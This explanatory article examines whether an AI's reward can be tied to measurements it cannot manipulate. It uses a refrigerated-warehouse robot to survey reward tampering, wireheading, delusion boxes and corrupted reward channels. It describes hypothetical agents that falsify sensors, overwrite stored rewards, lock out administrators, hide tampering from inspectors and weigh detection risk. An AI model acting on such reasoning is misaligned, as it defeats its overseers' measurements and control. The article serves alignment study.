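# Tamper-proof reward grounding: can an AI's objective be anchored to measurements it cannot manipulate?

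## What it means to tie reward to a measurement

Tamper-proof reward grounding is the idea of training an AI system on readings from an instrument it cannot falsify. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The score can come from a person's judgement, the rules of a game, or a sensor in the physical world. Advocates of using a sensor hope that a system will learn to improve the world if that is the only way it can raise its score.

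The program that learns is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. It then receives a number (the reward) and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that make a useful chemical. The state includes thermocouple readings, the actions set a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward might be the rate at which the bacteria produce the chemical.

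The same chapter puts the reward outside the agent by definition. Whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as environment, and the reward computation "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily" because it defines the task. But a real robot is an embedded agent that shares a building with its sensors and perhaps a computer with its reward program, so the textbook's stipulation becomes an engineering claim that may be false. The textbook also allows the agent to know a great deal about how its reward is produced, since the boundary depends only on what the agent can control.

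### The links of the reward process

Suppose a robot runs a refrigerated food warehouse. It works the compressor, opens the doors for lorries and moves pallets. It receives a reward of 1 for every minute in which a thermometer on the wall reads 4 °C or less, and 0 for every other minute. This is a measured reward because it comes from an instrument rather than a person's judgment of the robot's work.

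The reward process is the chain of steps between the food and the robot's training, and each step can go wrong. It starts with the intended quantity, the fact about the world that the owner wants improved, which here is the condition of the food. No instrument measures that directly, so temperature serves as a proxy. The sensor is a thermometer, which converts the temperature of its own bulb into a voltage. A robot with an arm could pack ice around the bulb and let the rest of the store warm to 15 °C. The signal line is the cable that carries the voltage from the thermometer to a computer. The robot could feed this cable the voltage that corresponds to 3 °C.

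On the computer, the reward program compares the reading with the limit and returns 1 or 0. A robot with access to the file could change the 4 to a 40. The computer then stores the result in memory as the reward until the learning algorithm reads it, and a robot with access to that memory could write a 1 there whatever the program returned. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical example of this last case, in which an automated system administrator inspects a suspicious process and finds a variable that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the machine with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

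The last link is the training update. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses REINFORCE, one of the simplest kinds. It subtracts a running average of past rewards from the newest reward, then makes the behaviour that came just before more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update doesn't depend on how the reward was produced. A minute of good refrigeration and a minute with ice on the bulb both give a reward of 1, so the update strengthens whichever behaviour came before it.

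### Tampering, and reward hacking without tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward tampering" to mean an agent's inappropriate influence on its own reward process, and divides it by what the agent interferes with. In a simplified version of the paper's notation, the robot's reward is *r* = *R*(*O*(*s*)), where *s* is the part of the world that matters to the task, *O* turns it into a reading and *R* turns the reading into a number. Doing the task properly improves *s*. Input tampering, such as the ice and the false voltage, changes *O* so that the reward program receives false information. Reward-function tampering changes *R*, as the edited limit does, or replaces its output, as the overwritten number does. Everitt and Hutter point out that a corrupted reward signal affects one time step, while a corrupted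 program may keep producing corrupted rewards.

Both definitions depend on what the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with the reward function when it breaks the conditions under which the designer expects the program to match the intended reward. Those conditions usually cover the program's source code and any feedback that trains or corrects it. If the owner wants to lower the limit to 2 °C for a delivery of fish, and the robot jams the wireless link to keep the easier limit, it has tampered without editing anything.

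Input tampering means changing the relation between the reading and the task-relevant facts beyond the range the designer allowed for. The definition specifies task-relevant facts because a sensor can work correctly while its input is being tampered with. A camera with a picture taped over its lens still shows what is in front of it, and a thermometer packed in ice correctly reports the temperature of its bulb. A seal on the thermometer's casing would stay intact, and a cryptographic signature on its readings would be valid.

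Reward hacking is a wider class than tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and much of it involves no tampering. The owner of the cold store asked for "4 °C or less" and forgot to set a lower limit. A robot that chills the whole building to −20 °C collects full reward with an accurate thermometer and an unaltered program, while the lettuce freezes and spoils. The robot could also keep warm air out by refusing to open the doors to lorries. *AI Finds A Way* would put the frozen lettuce under flawed rewards, where the remedy is to revise what earns reward. The closed doors look more like its other category, an environment with too few constraints, where the remedy is to fix or restrict the environment. The paper describes the boundary between the two as fuzzy, and the doors could arguably go under either.

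*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The thermometer reward does not meet this definition. A store held at 3 °C occasionally drifts above the limit while a lorry unloads, which lowers the reward a little each time. Cooling the store to −20 °C avoids these losses and so raises the proxy reward, but it ruins the food.

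The line between tampering and this other kind of hacking, which many authors call gaming, is also not perfectly clear. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a false input makes the reward program produce the wrong reward.

### What people have meant by "wireheading"

Wireheading, an older word for much of this problem, comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that weak currents through an electrode in the brain could act as a reward. According to Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, one rat pressed a lever that stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds, and another, after 24 hours without food, stopped at the point in a maze where it received the current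 and never went on to the food.

Writers on AI have since applied "wireheading" to different acts. *Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the broadest careful definition: an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel, intended to measure some goal, instead of moving towards the goal. Armstrong's example is an AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. The AI wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, or if it builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps them full of air. If it instead raises the pressure of the whole atmosphere by filling it with carbon dioxide, it badly fails its makers, but Armstrong does not count this as wireheading because the change is on the same scale as the goal. He concedes that the domes could grow and merge until they enclosed the planet, and that no sharp point separates the two cases.

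Africa and Ting likewise use the word for any manipulation of the measurement process. Everitt and colleagues keep it for tampering with the reward program or its output. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists four things that people call by the name and reserves it for direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm. Applied to the cold store, these usages disagree about three acts out of four:

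| Act | Kind of tampering | Armstrong | Africa and Ting | Everitt and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice on the thermometer | Input | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| False voltage on the cable | Input | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limit changed from 4 to 40 | Reward function | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored reward overwritten | Reward function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

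Africa and Ting argue that different kinds of reward hacking need different cures. A badly chosen reward needs better specification, whereas manipulation of the measurement needs a system whose agent does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it. This answers a reader of Armstrong's post who asked why the kinds should be distinguished at all, since a reward that matches the real goal would cure every one of them. In the cold store, adding a lower limit of 0 °C saves the lettuce but does not prevent the manipulation with ice. A tamper-proof thermometer would prevent that manipulation, but the lettuce would still freeze, because even complete tamper-proofing does not change the choice of what to measure.

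### When an agent can have a reason to tamper

An agent may be able to tamper without having any reason to. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when it can have a reason. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, circles facts about the world, diamonds the things the agent maximises, and arrows causal influence. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Since influence travels only along the arrows, an agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a causal path from its actions to its reward.

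In the cold store, the owner's intended path runs from the compressor through the air, the thermometer and the program to the reward. The robot's arm opens a second path that joins the first at the thermometer, and its access to the computer opens others that join at the program and at the stored number. If a second thermometer's readings go only into an inspector's logbook, the robot can't gain reward by falsifying the logbook, because no path leads from it to the reward. But if the inspector uses the logbook to decide whether to correct the reward program, a path runs through the inspector, and the robot could gain reward by falsifying the logbook.

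The rule can show that a system has no reason to tamper, but it can't show that the system has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. For example, when the store sits at 2 °C during a cold January with the compressor off, the diagram still contains every path to the thermometer, but putting ice on the bulb would earn no extra reward.

Everitt and colleagues also observe that if something affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, the robot has reason to keep a thermometer accurate if it merely consults it before switching on the compressor. If the same thermometer also sets the robot's reward, falsifying it may deprive the robot of information it needs. Giving the reward program its own thermometer removes that deterrent and leaves a stronger net incentive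 to tamper, even though a dedicated reward sensor may seem like the careful option.

In theory, a very small gain is enough for tampering to maximise reward. Suppose lorries arrive at random, so that even the best refrigeration has a one-in-twenty chance of a reading above 4 °C in any minute. Honest work then earns at most 0.95 a minute on average, while reliable tampering earns 1. Africa and Ting prove that under such conditions the reward-maximising policy always tampers, and that the advantage of tampering now over working now is at least this difference, here 0.05, however heavily the agent discounts the future. But the conditions are strict. Tampering must be available in every state and must yield the maximum reward every time, which ice would not do because it melts.

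The proof also concerns the policy that maximises reward, which a trained system may not have learned. If a robot never tries ice, it receives no reward for doing so, and training can't reinforce the behaviour. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* adds that a trained policy need not end up pursuing the reward function. An agent may therefore tamper because it plans for reward and foresees that tampering would increase it, or because training reinforced tampering that it first did by chance.

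Any scheme for a tamper-proof reward thus has to address both whether the agent can tamper and whether its design gives it a reason to. The agent can tamper if anything it does can affect the thermometer, the cable, the program or the stored number other than through the food. It has a reason to if tampering would raise what it optimises. A steel cage around the thermometer limits the agent's ability to tamper. Designing the robot to judge its plans by the expected condition of the food, rather than by the reward it expects to receive, addresses its reason to tamper, and such a robot might leave the thermometer alone even without a cage.

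## The case for measured rewards and the argument that an agent will interfere with them

Companies commonly train language models on people's opinions of their answers. For example, an expert picks the better of two pieces of medical advice, and the model learns to give more advice like it, before any patient has followed either. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls this "human prejudgement" and proposes replacing most of it with measurement. Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook that defines the reward as outside the agent's control, and David Silver led Google DeepMind's work on programs that play Go.

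Silver and Sutton object to human ratings mainly because they limit an agent's performance, rather than on safety grounds. If a rater scores a good strategy too low, the agent learns to avoid it, so the agent can't get far beyond what the rater already knows. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant might earn reward from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent working on global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels. A person can also provide a grounded reward, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good, because she is judging the cake rather than the recipe.

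Suppose the owner of the cold store scores the robot's plan each evening and ignores the thermometer. The robot proposes to chill the store to 1 °C overnight, when electricity is cheap, and let it warm slowly during the day. The owner thinks this is wasteful and marks it down. With the thermometer reward, the robot could have found out that the plan works. The same example supports a safety argument, though Silver and Sutton don't make it in this form. If the owner scores plans, the robot can raise its score by writing more persuasive ones, but persuasion doesn't change the temperature of a thermometer bulb.

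Silver and Sutton make some safety arguments of their own, with hedges. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when equipment fails or when people show that they are unhappy with it. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement. People can also correct a badly chosen reward as they go. But Silver and Sutton concede that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their scheme for correcting rewards does not guarantee perfect alignment.

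The scheme is what they call bi-level optimisation. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements:

*r* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a measurement and each *w* is its weight. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network in place of the sum. At the lower level, the agent acts to maximise *r*. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights to raise the user's reported satisfaction. In the cold store, when the owner finds frozen lettuce and complains, the system puts a negative weight on minutes below 0 °C. When the owner complains about lorries waiting outside, it adds a positive weight for pallets unloaded. The scheme would fix both of the earlier examples of reward hacking that involved no tampering, and the owner wouldn't have to foresee either.

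Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now pursuing the idea. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the company in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as scaling up reinforcement learning with no human data.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had proposed a different kind of measured reward three years earlier. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), describes agents whose behaviour comes from built-in objectives. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarises the design's "cost module", which has two components. The intrinsic cost is a hard-wired program that computes the agent's immediate discomfort as a single number, and a trainable critic predicts its future values. The agent tries to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run, so the cost works like a reward with its sign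 reversed.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes the passages that specify what this module would measure. For a robot, the measurements include excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or chemicals, power consumption and low battery charge. LeCun also suggests social terms for the company of people, their praise, and the joy or pain of those nearby. He wants the module to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it and the agent's behaviour cannot collapse or drift towards something bad. A separate component may still adjust the cost for different tasks.

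In the cold store, LeCun's approach would amount to burning the 4 °C limit into a chip. The robot could no longer raise the limit to 40 °C, but the owner couldn't lower it to 2 °C for a delivery of fish either. Silver and Sutton's approach keeps the limit adjustable, which leaves a channel that the robot might influence. A designer who wants the limit to be both adjustable and safe from the robot needs a channel that responds only to the owner, and neither paper explains how to build one.

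### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like reinforcement learning agents acceptable motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely route to very powerful AI. He disagrees with them about what the agents would want. Byrnes (2025), *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, uses their example of a user who asks an assistant to improve her fitness. The system turns this request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. A capable enough agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug her so that the tracker records more sleep, or force her to exercise without end.

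The paint shaker is input tampering because the tracker records steps that nobody took. The forced exercise is reward hacking without tampering, because the steps are real and the tracker counts them correctly. A tracker that stopped working when it left the user's wrist would prevent the use of the paint shaker but not the forced exercise. In Byrnes's other example, an agent helps a user learn Spanish and earns reward from her exam result. The agent might tamper with the result by bribing the examiner, or it might hack the reward without tampering by stealing money to hire tutors, which would leave the exam accurate.

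Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer that users would correct the weights. He replies that choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every one of them would lead a powerful agent to behave badly. He doesn't think the upper level escapes the problem either, because the user's satisfaction is a signal the agent can influence. Silver had argued on DeepMind's podcast that a system that started to make too many paperclips would notice people's distress and change course, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes points out that if distress signals lower the reward, the agent can gain by suppressing the signals or altering the people who give them.

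The cold store shows where the correction scheme would work poorly even with a much weaker agent. The owner complained about the lettuce because she could see it. If the robot packs ice around the bulb, the log shows a steady 3 °C, and she may be satisfied until the food begins to smell. While she is satisfied, nothing would prompt the upper level to change the reward, and for some days it would strengthen the wrong one.

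Byrnes's claim that every choice of weights is bad is harder to accept for ordinary systems. A fitness app that can only send messages cannot reach a paint shaker, and the user can delete it if it nags too much. Byrnes says that the usual method (train the agent, see what it does, switch it off and change the reward if necessary) works well today, but he thinks it fails once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. One reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes replied that he expects the usual method to keep working for the language models of the time, which get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. He is concerned about later systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning.

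Sutton replied to the post on the social network X, and Byrnes answered him there. Sutton's public comments since then have been more general. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he told a conference in September 2025 that the fear of AI is exaggerated and that some people and organisations who benefit from the fear stoke it. His remarks were about the people who worry and don't address whether an agent could gain by shaking a step tracker.

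Byrnes makes two separate objections to LeCun. The first concerns the terms that measure the machine's own condition. An agent that avoids low battery charge has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and similar reasons apply to avoiding damage and satisfying curiosity. Accurate measurements would not remove this problem, because these terms measure the agent's interests rather than the owner's.

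Byrnes also objects to the cost module's social terms, which no simple instrument can measure. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would be implemented. He imagines that people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for signs of joy, pain or praise. Engineers then train a neural network on these ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. If Byrnes's guess is right, the hard-wired module still depends on human ratings, but nobody can correct them after the network is frozen.

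The agent might then discover that the frozen network gives extreme scores to certain films of happy people with oddly altered textures. It could make such films and watch them on a loop. Making the network immutable prevents reward-function tampering, but the agent can still manipulate the network's input.

A reader objected that LeCun's module would receive the agent's internal representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the network harder to fool. But people would then have to label representations that they can't easily interpret, and those representations would keep changing as the agent learned, while the module stayed fixed. Another reader argued that immutability is a matter of degree, and that a fixed module is just one that engineers update very slowly, between versions. Such updates would let the owner correct the module, but errors would remain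 until the next version.

In LeCun's design, the module can score future states predicted by the agent's world model before the agent acts, a feature that Byrnes's film example may understate. If the predicted state includes warm food, a plan to ice the thermometer could receive a bad score even though the reading would be good. Whether rewards based on an agent's beliefs can be made to work this way depends on what the internal representation contains and who decides which parts of it the module reads.

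### The delusion box

Byrnes's examples each describe a particular trick. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask more generally which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could do so at will.

Ring and Orseau start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as going through the usual cycle of actions, observations and rewards while uncertain about what its environment is. The model assumes that the agent stands outside the environment, which Ring and Orseau consider unrealistic. They first relax this assumption by adding a "delusion box", a device that gives the agent direct control over its inputs. The agent chooses a function *d*, and when the environment sends the input *x*, the agent receives *d*(*x*) instead. Leaving the box alone means choosing *d*(*x*) = *x*. In the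 cold store, the box could turn any temperature into 3 °C or any reward into 1, so it covers both input tampering and the overwritten reward.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ in what they maximise.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward that reaches it. Since the reward is part of the input, the agent can set *d* to deliver the highest possible reward every time, and the state of the food no longer affects its total. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI. He argued that such an agent would find ways to control its reward channel rather than do what its users meant the rewards to teach.

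A goal-seeking agent, which works towards a definite result instead of a score, can also interfere with its measurements. Suppose the robot's goal is for a probe to show 4 °C or less for every pallet as it leaves the building. This goal is still a condition on the robot's inputs. The box can supply twenty good probe readings as easily as a reward of 1, so the robot can reach its goal without cooling any pallets.

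The prediction-seeking agent gets its utility from predicting its next input correctly. Real cold stores are hard to predict because lorries arrive at odd times and compressors fail. The agent can do better by making the box always show 3 °C and predicting that reading.

A knowledge-seeking agent gains only from inputs that tell it something about the world. Suppose the robot has four equally likely explanations for a warm patch near the doors. It gains from a true reading that rules out two of them, but a reading it composed itself rules out none, because the same reading would have appeared under all four. The agent might try the box once to learn what it does, but after that the box can only block information the agent wants. This is why Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves completely as expected.

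A knowledge-seeking robot in a cold store would keep its thermometer accurate because its utility depends on the accuracy of its inputs. But its utility doesn't depend on keeping food fresh, and it might let a crate of fish spoil to learn how long that takes. The utility of the other three agents depends on what the inputs contain, and so does that of a robot that earns 1 for every reading of 4 °C or less. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responds by computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its inputs. This requires the model to be accurate.

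Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They find that, under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent now behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, meaning to keep its code intact. In the cold store, the robot using the box collects 60 units of reward an hour whatever happens to the food. It can't raise that rate, so it can increase its total only by making sure that it keeps running unaltered.

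All of this assumes that the delusion box already exists and that the agent can use it at any time. An actual robot first has to work out that building one would increase its reward, and then has to build it from physical materials.

### A perfect measurement and the camera that reads it

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that doesn't know in advance what its reward depends on. It has to learn this from experience, and it then plans to get as much reward as it can.

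Their illustration is a box whose display shows how good the state of the world is. A camera faces the display, and a computer reads the number in the image and passes it to the agent as reward. The example favors the designer by assuming that the box is always right. The designer doesn't need a proxy, such as a thermometer reading for the condition of the food, and can't have chosen the wrong thing to measure. The only imperfect part is the link between the box and the agent.

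A capable agent will look for an explanation of its rewards, and at least two explanations fit. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, which is what the designer intended. Another is that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers are the same as long as the camera has a clear view of the display. But if the agent holds a card with a 1 on it between the camera and the box, the camera records a 1 whatever the box shows, so the numbers can differ.

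The cold store has the same structure. The robot might believe that its reward depends on the air in the store, or that it depends on the voltage in the thermometer cable:

| Situation | Reward if it depends on the air | Reward if it depends on the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Air at 3 °C, cable untouched | 1 | 1 |
| Air at 6 °C, cable untouched | 0 | 0 |
| Air at 6 °C, false voltage for 3 °C | 0 | 1 |

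Normal operation produces only the first two situations. After a year the robot has 525,600 minutes of data, and both hypotheses predicted all of it equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one predicted the data than the other. Here that factor is 1, so the robot has learned nothing about which hypothesis is right. Better refrigeration or a more accurate thermometer would not change this.

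The designer could try to teach the difference by staging the third situation. She puts a false voltage on the cable, sees that the air is warm, and overrides the computer so that it sends a 0. That refutes the idea that the cable alone determines the reward. But the robot can still suppose that its reward is whatever the computer finally sends, including any override, which fits both the old data and the new. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that".

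The intended hypothesis has no such protection, because the robot can test it by tampering. If the robot supplies a false voltage and receives a 1 while the store is warm, it learns that the reward didn't depend on the air temperature.

### What the test is worth

Suppose, as before, that honest work earns 0.95 a minute on average and that a false voltage would earn 1 if the cable is what counts. Fitting the device takes the robot away from the compressor for twenty minutes, during which the store warms up and it earns nothing. If the test fails, it removes the device and goes back to work, having lost 19 units. If *p* is the probability that the robot gives to the cable hypothesis and *T* is the number of minutes it has left, the test is worth doing when

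*p* × (0.05*T* − 1) > 19

For a robot that plans a year ahead, the left side is *p* × 26,279, so it should run the test if it gives the cable hypothesis a probability of more than about 1 in 1,400. A robot that plans only eight hours ahead has *T* = 480, and it should run the test only if it gives the hypothesis a probability of at least 83%. Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of myopia as one remedy, along with imitating people and risk aversion.

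The calculation ignores the chance of detection. If the owner might catch the robot immediately and switch it off for good, tampering is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below 5%, because the robot would be risking 0.95 a minute to gain another 0.05. Even a fairly careless inspector would be enough to deter it. But the deterrent weakens as the honest task gets harder. If the compressor is old and good work yields a reward of only 0.60 a minute, the robot should accept a risk of up to 40%.

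An agent that makes this calculation also has a reason to reduce the risk by hiding the device or removing the owner. This connects to Ring and Orseau's result about survival, since an agent that already receives the maximum reward can still gain by protecting its supply of reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that Cohen and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced agent would, as a result, outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

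### Which assumptions carry the argument

The conclusion about energy needs a good deal more than the conclusion about the cable. To get from a learned reward to a dangerous intervention, the argument relies on roughly the following assumptions:

- The agent plans over a long period to maximise the reward that it has learned to predict.
- It is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its reward, so the cable or the camera will occur to it.
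- It understands the value of information and will run a test when the expected gain exceeds the cost.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation that the designer intended.
- The test is cheap whichever explanation turns out to be true.
- Some action within its reach can take control of the reward, and it can outwit the people who try to stop it.

It is hard to call an agent advanced if it can't form good explanations or see the value of testing. A person doing the robot's job would think of the cable within a day.

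The assumption about built-in preferences is more doubtful. With a one-year horizon, the designer would have to get the robot's initial probability for the cable hypothesis below about 1 in 1,400. Bayes' rule would then keep it there, because ordinary data doesn't shift the odds. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and a system that has read a great deal of human writing might start with a strong expectation that a refrigeration task is about food. But a preference for simple explanations, the usual choice in models like AIXI, doesn't help the designer much, since "the voltage on this cable" is not obviously more complicated than "the condition of the food in this building".

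How much an agent stands to lose by running the test is also uncertain, and an owner can influence it. The 5% figure shows how much difference a modest chance of detection makes when honest work earns nearly as much reward as tampering. The threat of detection does less to stop a robot that can run its test unobserved, or one that does so poorly at the real task that it has little to lose.

The largest doubt is whether the agent plans for reward at all. The notes to Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* list this among the objections Cohen discussed, and experiments with language models are relevant to it. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though their brains would register the drug as highly rewarding. Some alcoholics go further and take medicine that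 makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function to match what they already want. A robot whose training had given it a similar attachment to cold food might understand the cable and still leave it alone.

Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because an agent that edits its own reward function to protect its existing aims is a problem for the designer if those aims are wrong. In the comments on *The Era of Experience* post, he adds that his case doesn't depend on the AI thinking explicitly about reward. He expects the same callous behaviour from an agent that came to regard such behaviour as normal. He may be right, but this is a different argument from Cohen and colleagues', and tamper-proof sensors would not address it.

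The same reasoning applies to rewards that people give. Cohen and colleagues write about people who send a reward to indicate that they are satisfied, and a rating typed on a keyboard also travels along a cable. Replacing the owner's opinion with a thermometer therefore changes which objects the robot would have to interfere with, but doesn't remove the ambiguity about what the reward depends on. Each choice has its own weakness. Flattery wouldn't affect a thermometer, but ice would, and a person walking past would see the ice.

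Where its assumptions hold, the argument shows that an agent has a reason to tamper, but not that it is able to. Ring and Orseau define their agents as able to tamper, and Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with enough possible actions will find a way. A robot bolted to the floor, with no arm and no network connection, could give the cable hypothesis a probability of 99% and still have no way to act on it. Designs that seal an agent in a room with its reward process try to put much more capable systems in that position.

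## What the agent must be unable to observe or alter

An agent that can do very little is easy to keep from tampering with its reward. Most designers want an agent that can do something useful, so they have to specify which of its abilities would let it corrupt the reward. Under the secure feedback assumption, the agent can change the feedback it receives only by changing the intended quantity. This assumption contains at least six conditions, and a cold store can fail any one of them while meeting the other five.

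- The agent has no influence on the scene in front of the sensor, except through the intended quantity. If this fails, the robot doesn't even need ice. It can stack the coldest pallets under the thermometer and leave a warm delivery of fish at the far end of the building.
- The agent has no influence on the sensor. If the robot can knock the thermometer so that it sticks at 3 °C, it will earn full reward right through a compressor failure.
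- The agent has no influence on the signal line. Suppose the computer repeats the last good reading whenever the cable goes dead. The robot then only has to pull out the plug on a cold morning.
- The agent has no influence on the reward program or its settings. A robot that can send email from the owner's account could ask the technician to raise the limit to 40 °C.
- The agent has no influence on the stored value. If this fails, the robot can earn 1 while the program's own log still records a 0 for every warm minute.
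- The agent has no channel to the world beyond those the designer counted. The compressor's motor might disturb the voltage in a thermometer cable that runs beside it, for example. By switching the motor on and off at the right moments, the robot could lower the reading without touching any part of the reward process.

The designer can try to protect the sensor, cable, program and memory with locks, casings and cryptography, though real hardware has a mixed record under attack. The scene is harder to protect because the robot's job is to change the air around the bulb, so she can't simply keep the robot away. She also can't inspect a channel she hasn't thought of.

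### Learning from a reward that may be false

If one of these conditions fails and nobody knows where, a well-meaning agent might try to work out from experience which of its rewards are accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) examine when this is possible.

They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of the cycle of states, actions and rewards, and add one element. A corrupt-reward Markov decision process consists of six things:

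⟨*S*, *A*, *R*, *T*, *Ṙ*, *C*⟩

*S*, *A* and *R* are the finite sets of possible states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1. *T* gives the probability of each next state, and *Ṙ*(*s*) is the true reward of state *s*, the one the designer intends. The new element is the corruption function *C*, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward the agent observes there:

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*))

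Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. *C* maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and can leave rewards unchanged elsewhere. Because *C* covers any mismatch between true and observed reward, it includes badly chosen rewards as well as tampering. The same definition fits a boat-racing program that lost every race and circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets.

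They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. Worst-case regret is the largest regret the agent could suffer in any of the worlds it might face. If the true reward and the corruption can be any functions at all, then for every policy *π* and any number of steps,

worst-case regret of *π* ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

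Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no agent, however capable, can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror image. In the cold store example, the first world is one where cold is good for the food and the thermometer works. In the mirror world, warmth is good for the food, but a fault reverses the observed reward. The robot observes a 1 for each cold minute and a 0 for each warm one in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart and behaves the same way in both. If it keeps the store cold for *x* minutes of an hour, it collects a true reward of *x* in the first world and 60 − *x* in the second. A robot that knew which world it was in would collect 60 in either. The regrets are therefore 60 − *x* and *x*, so one of them must be at least 30, which is half the worst policy's regret of 60.

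The mirror world seems absurd to a person because she knows about food and thermometers, but the theorem is about a learner without such knowledge. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. The shower robot also lacks this background knowledge, so it has no more reason to doubt the shower's reward than the reward for baking cakes.

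The second negative result is more troubling because it holds even under assumptions that favour the agent. At most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high true reward are common. Suppose the robot can run the store in ten ways, with rewards from 0.1 to 1, and at most two of the ten observed rewards are false. An agent that maximises observed reward may settle on a false 1. An agent that pursues only the true reward, and treats the observed one as evidence, may do the same. It picks the way that looks best, but its observations can't rule out that this way is really worth 0.1 and the worst-looking one is worth 1, in which case it loses 0.9 a minute for ever. A robot with no reason to tamper can still end up in the shower, because it can't learn that the shower's reward is false.

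### States that report on one another

The problem arises because the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, which Everitt and colleagues call self-observation. Observations made elsewhere therefore can't contradict the reward the robot observes in the shower. As a remedy, they consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state *s* receives a report *R̂*ₛ(*s*′), which may be blank, on the reward of a randomly chosen state *s*′. The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, and water in the bathroom wouldn't affect the answer. Later experiments with simulated agents adapted decoupled feedback to human approval.

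In this version a corrupt state is one that may send false reports. Some states may be safe, meaning that they never do, and at most *q* of the others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if it can reach every state and if, for every state *s*′, either

- at least one safe state reports on *s*′, or
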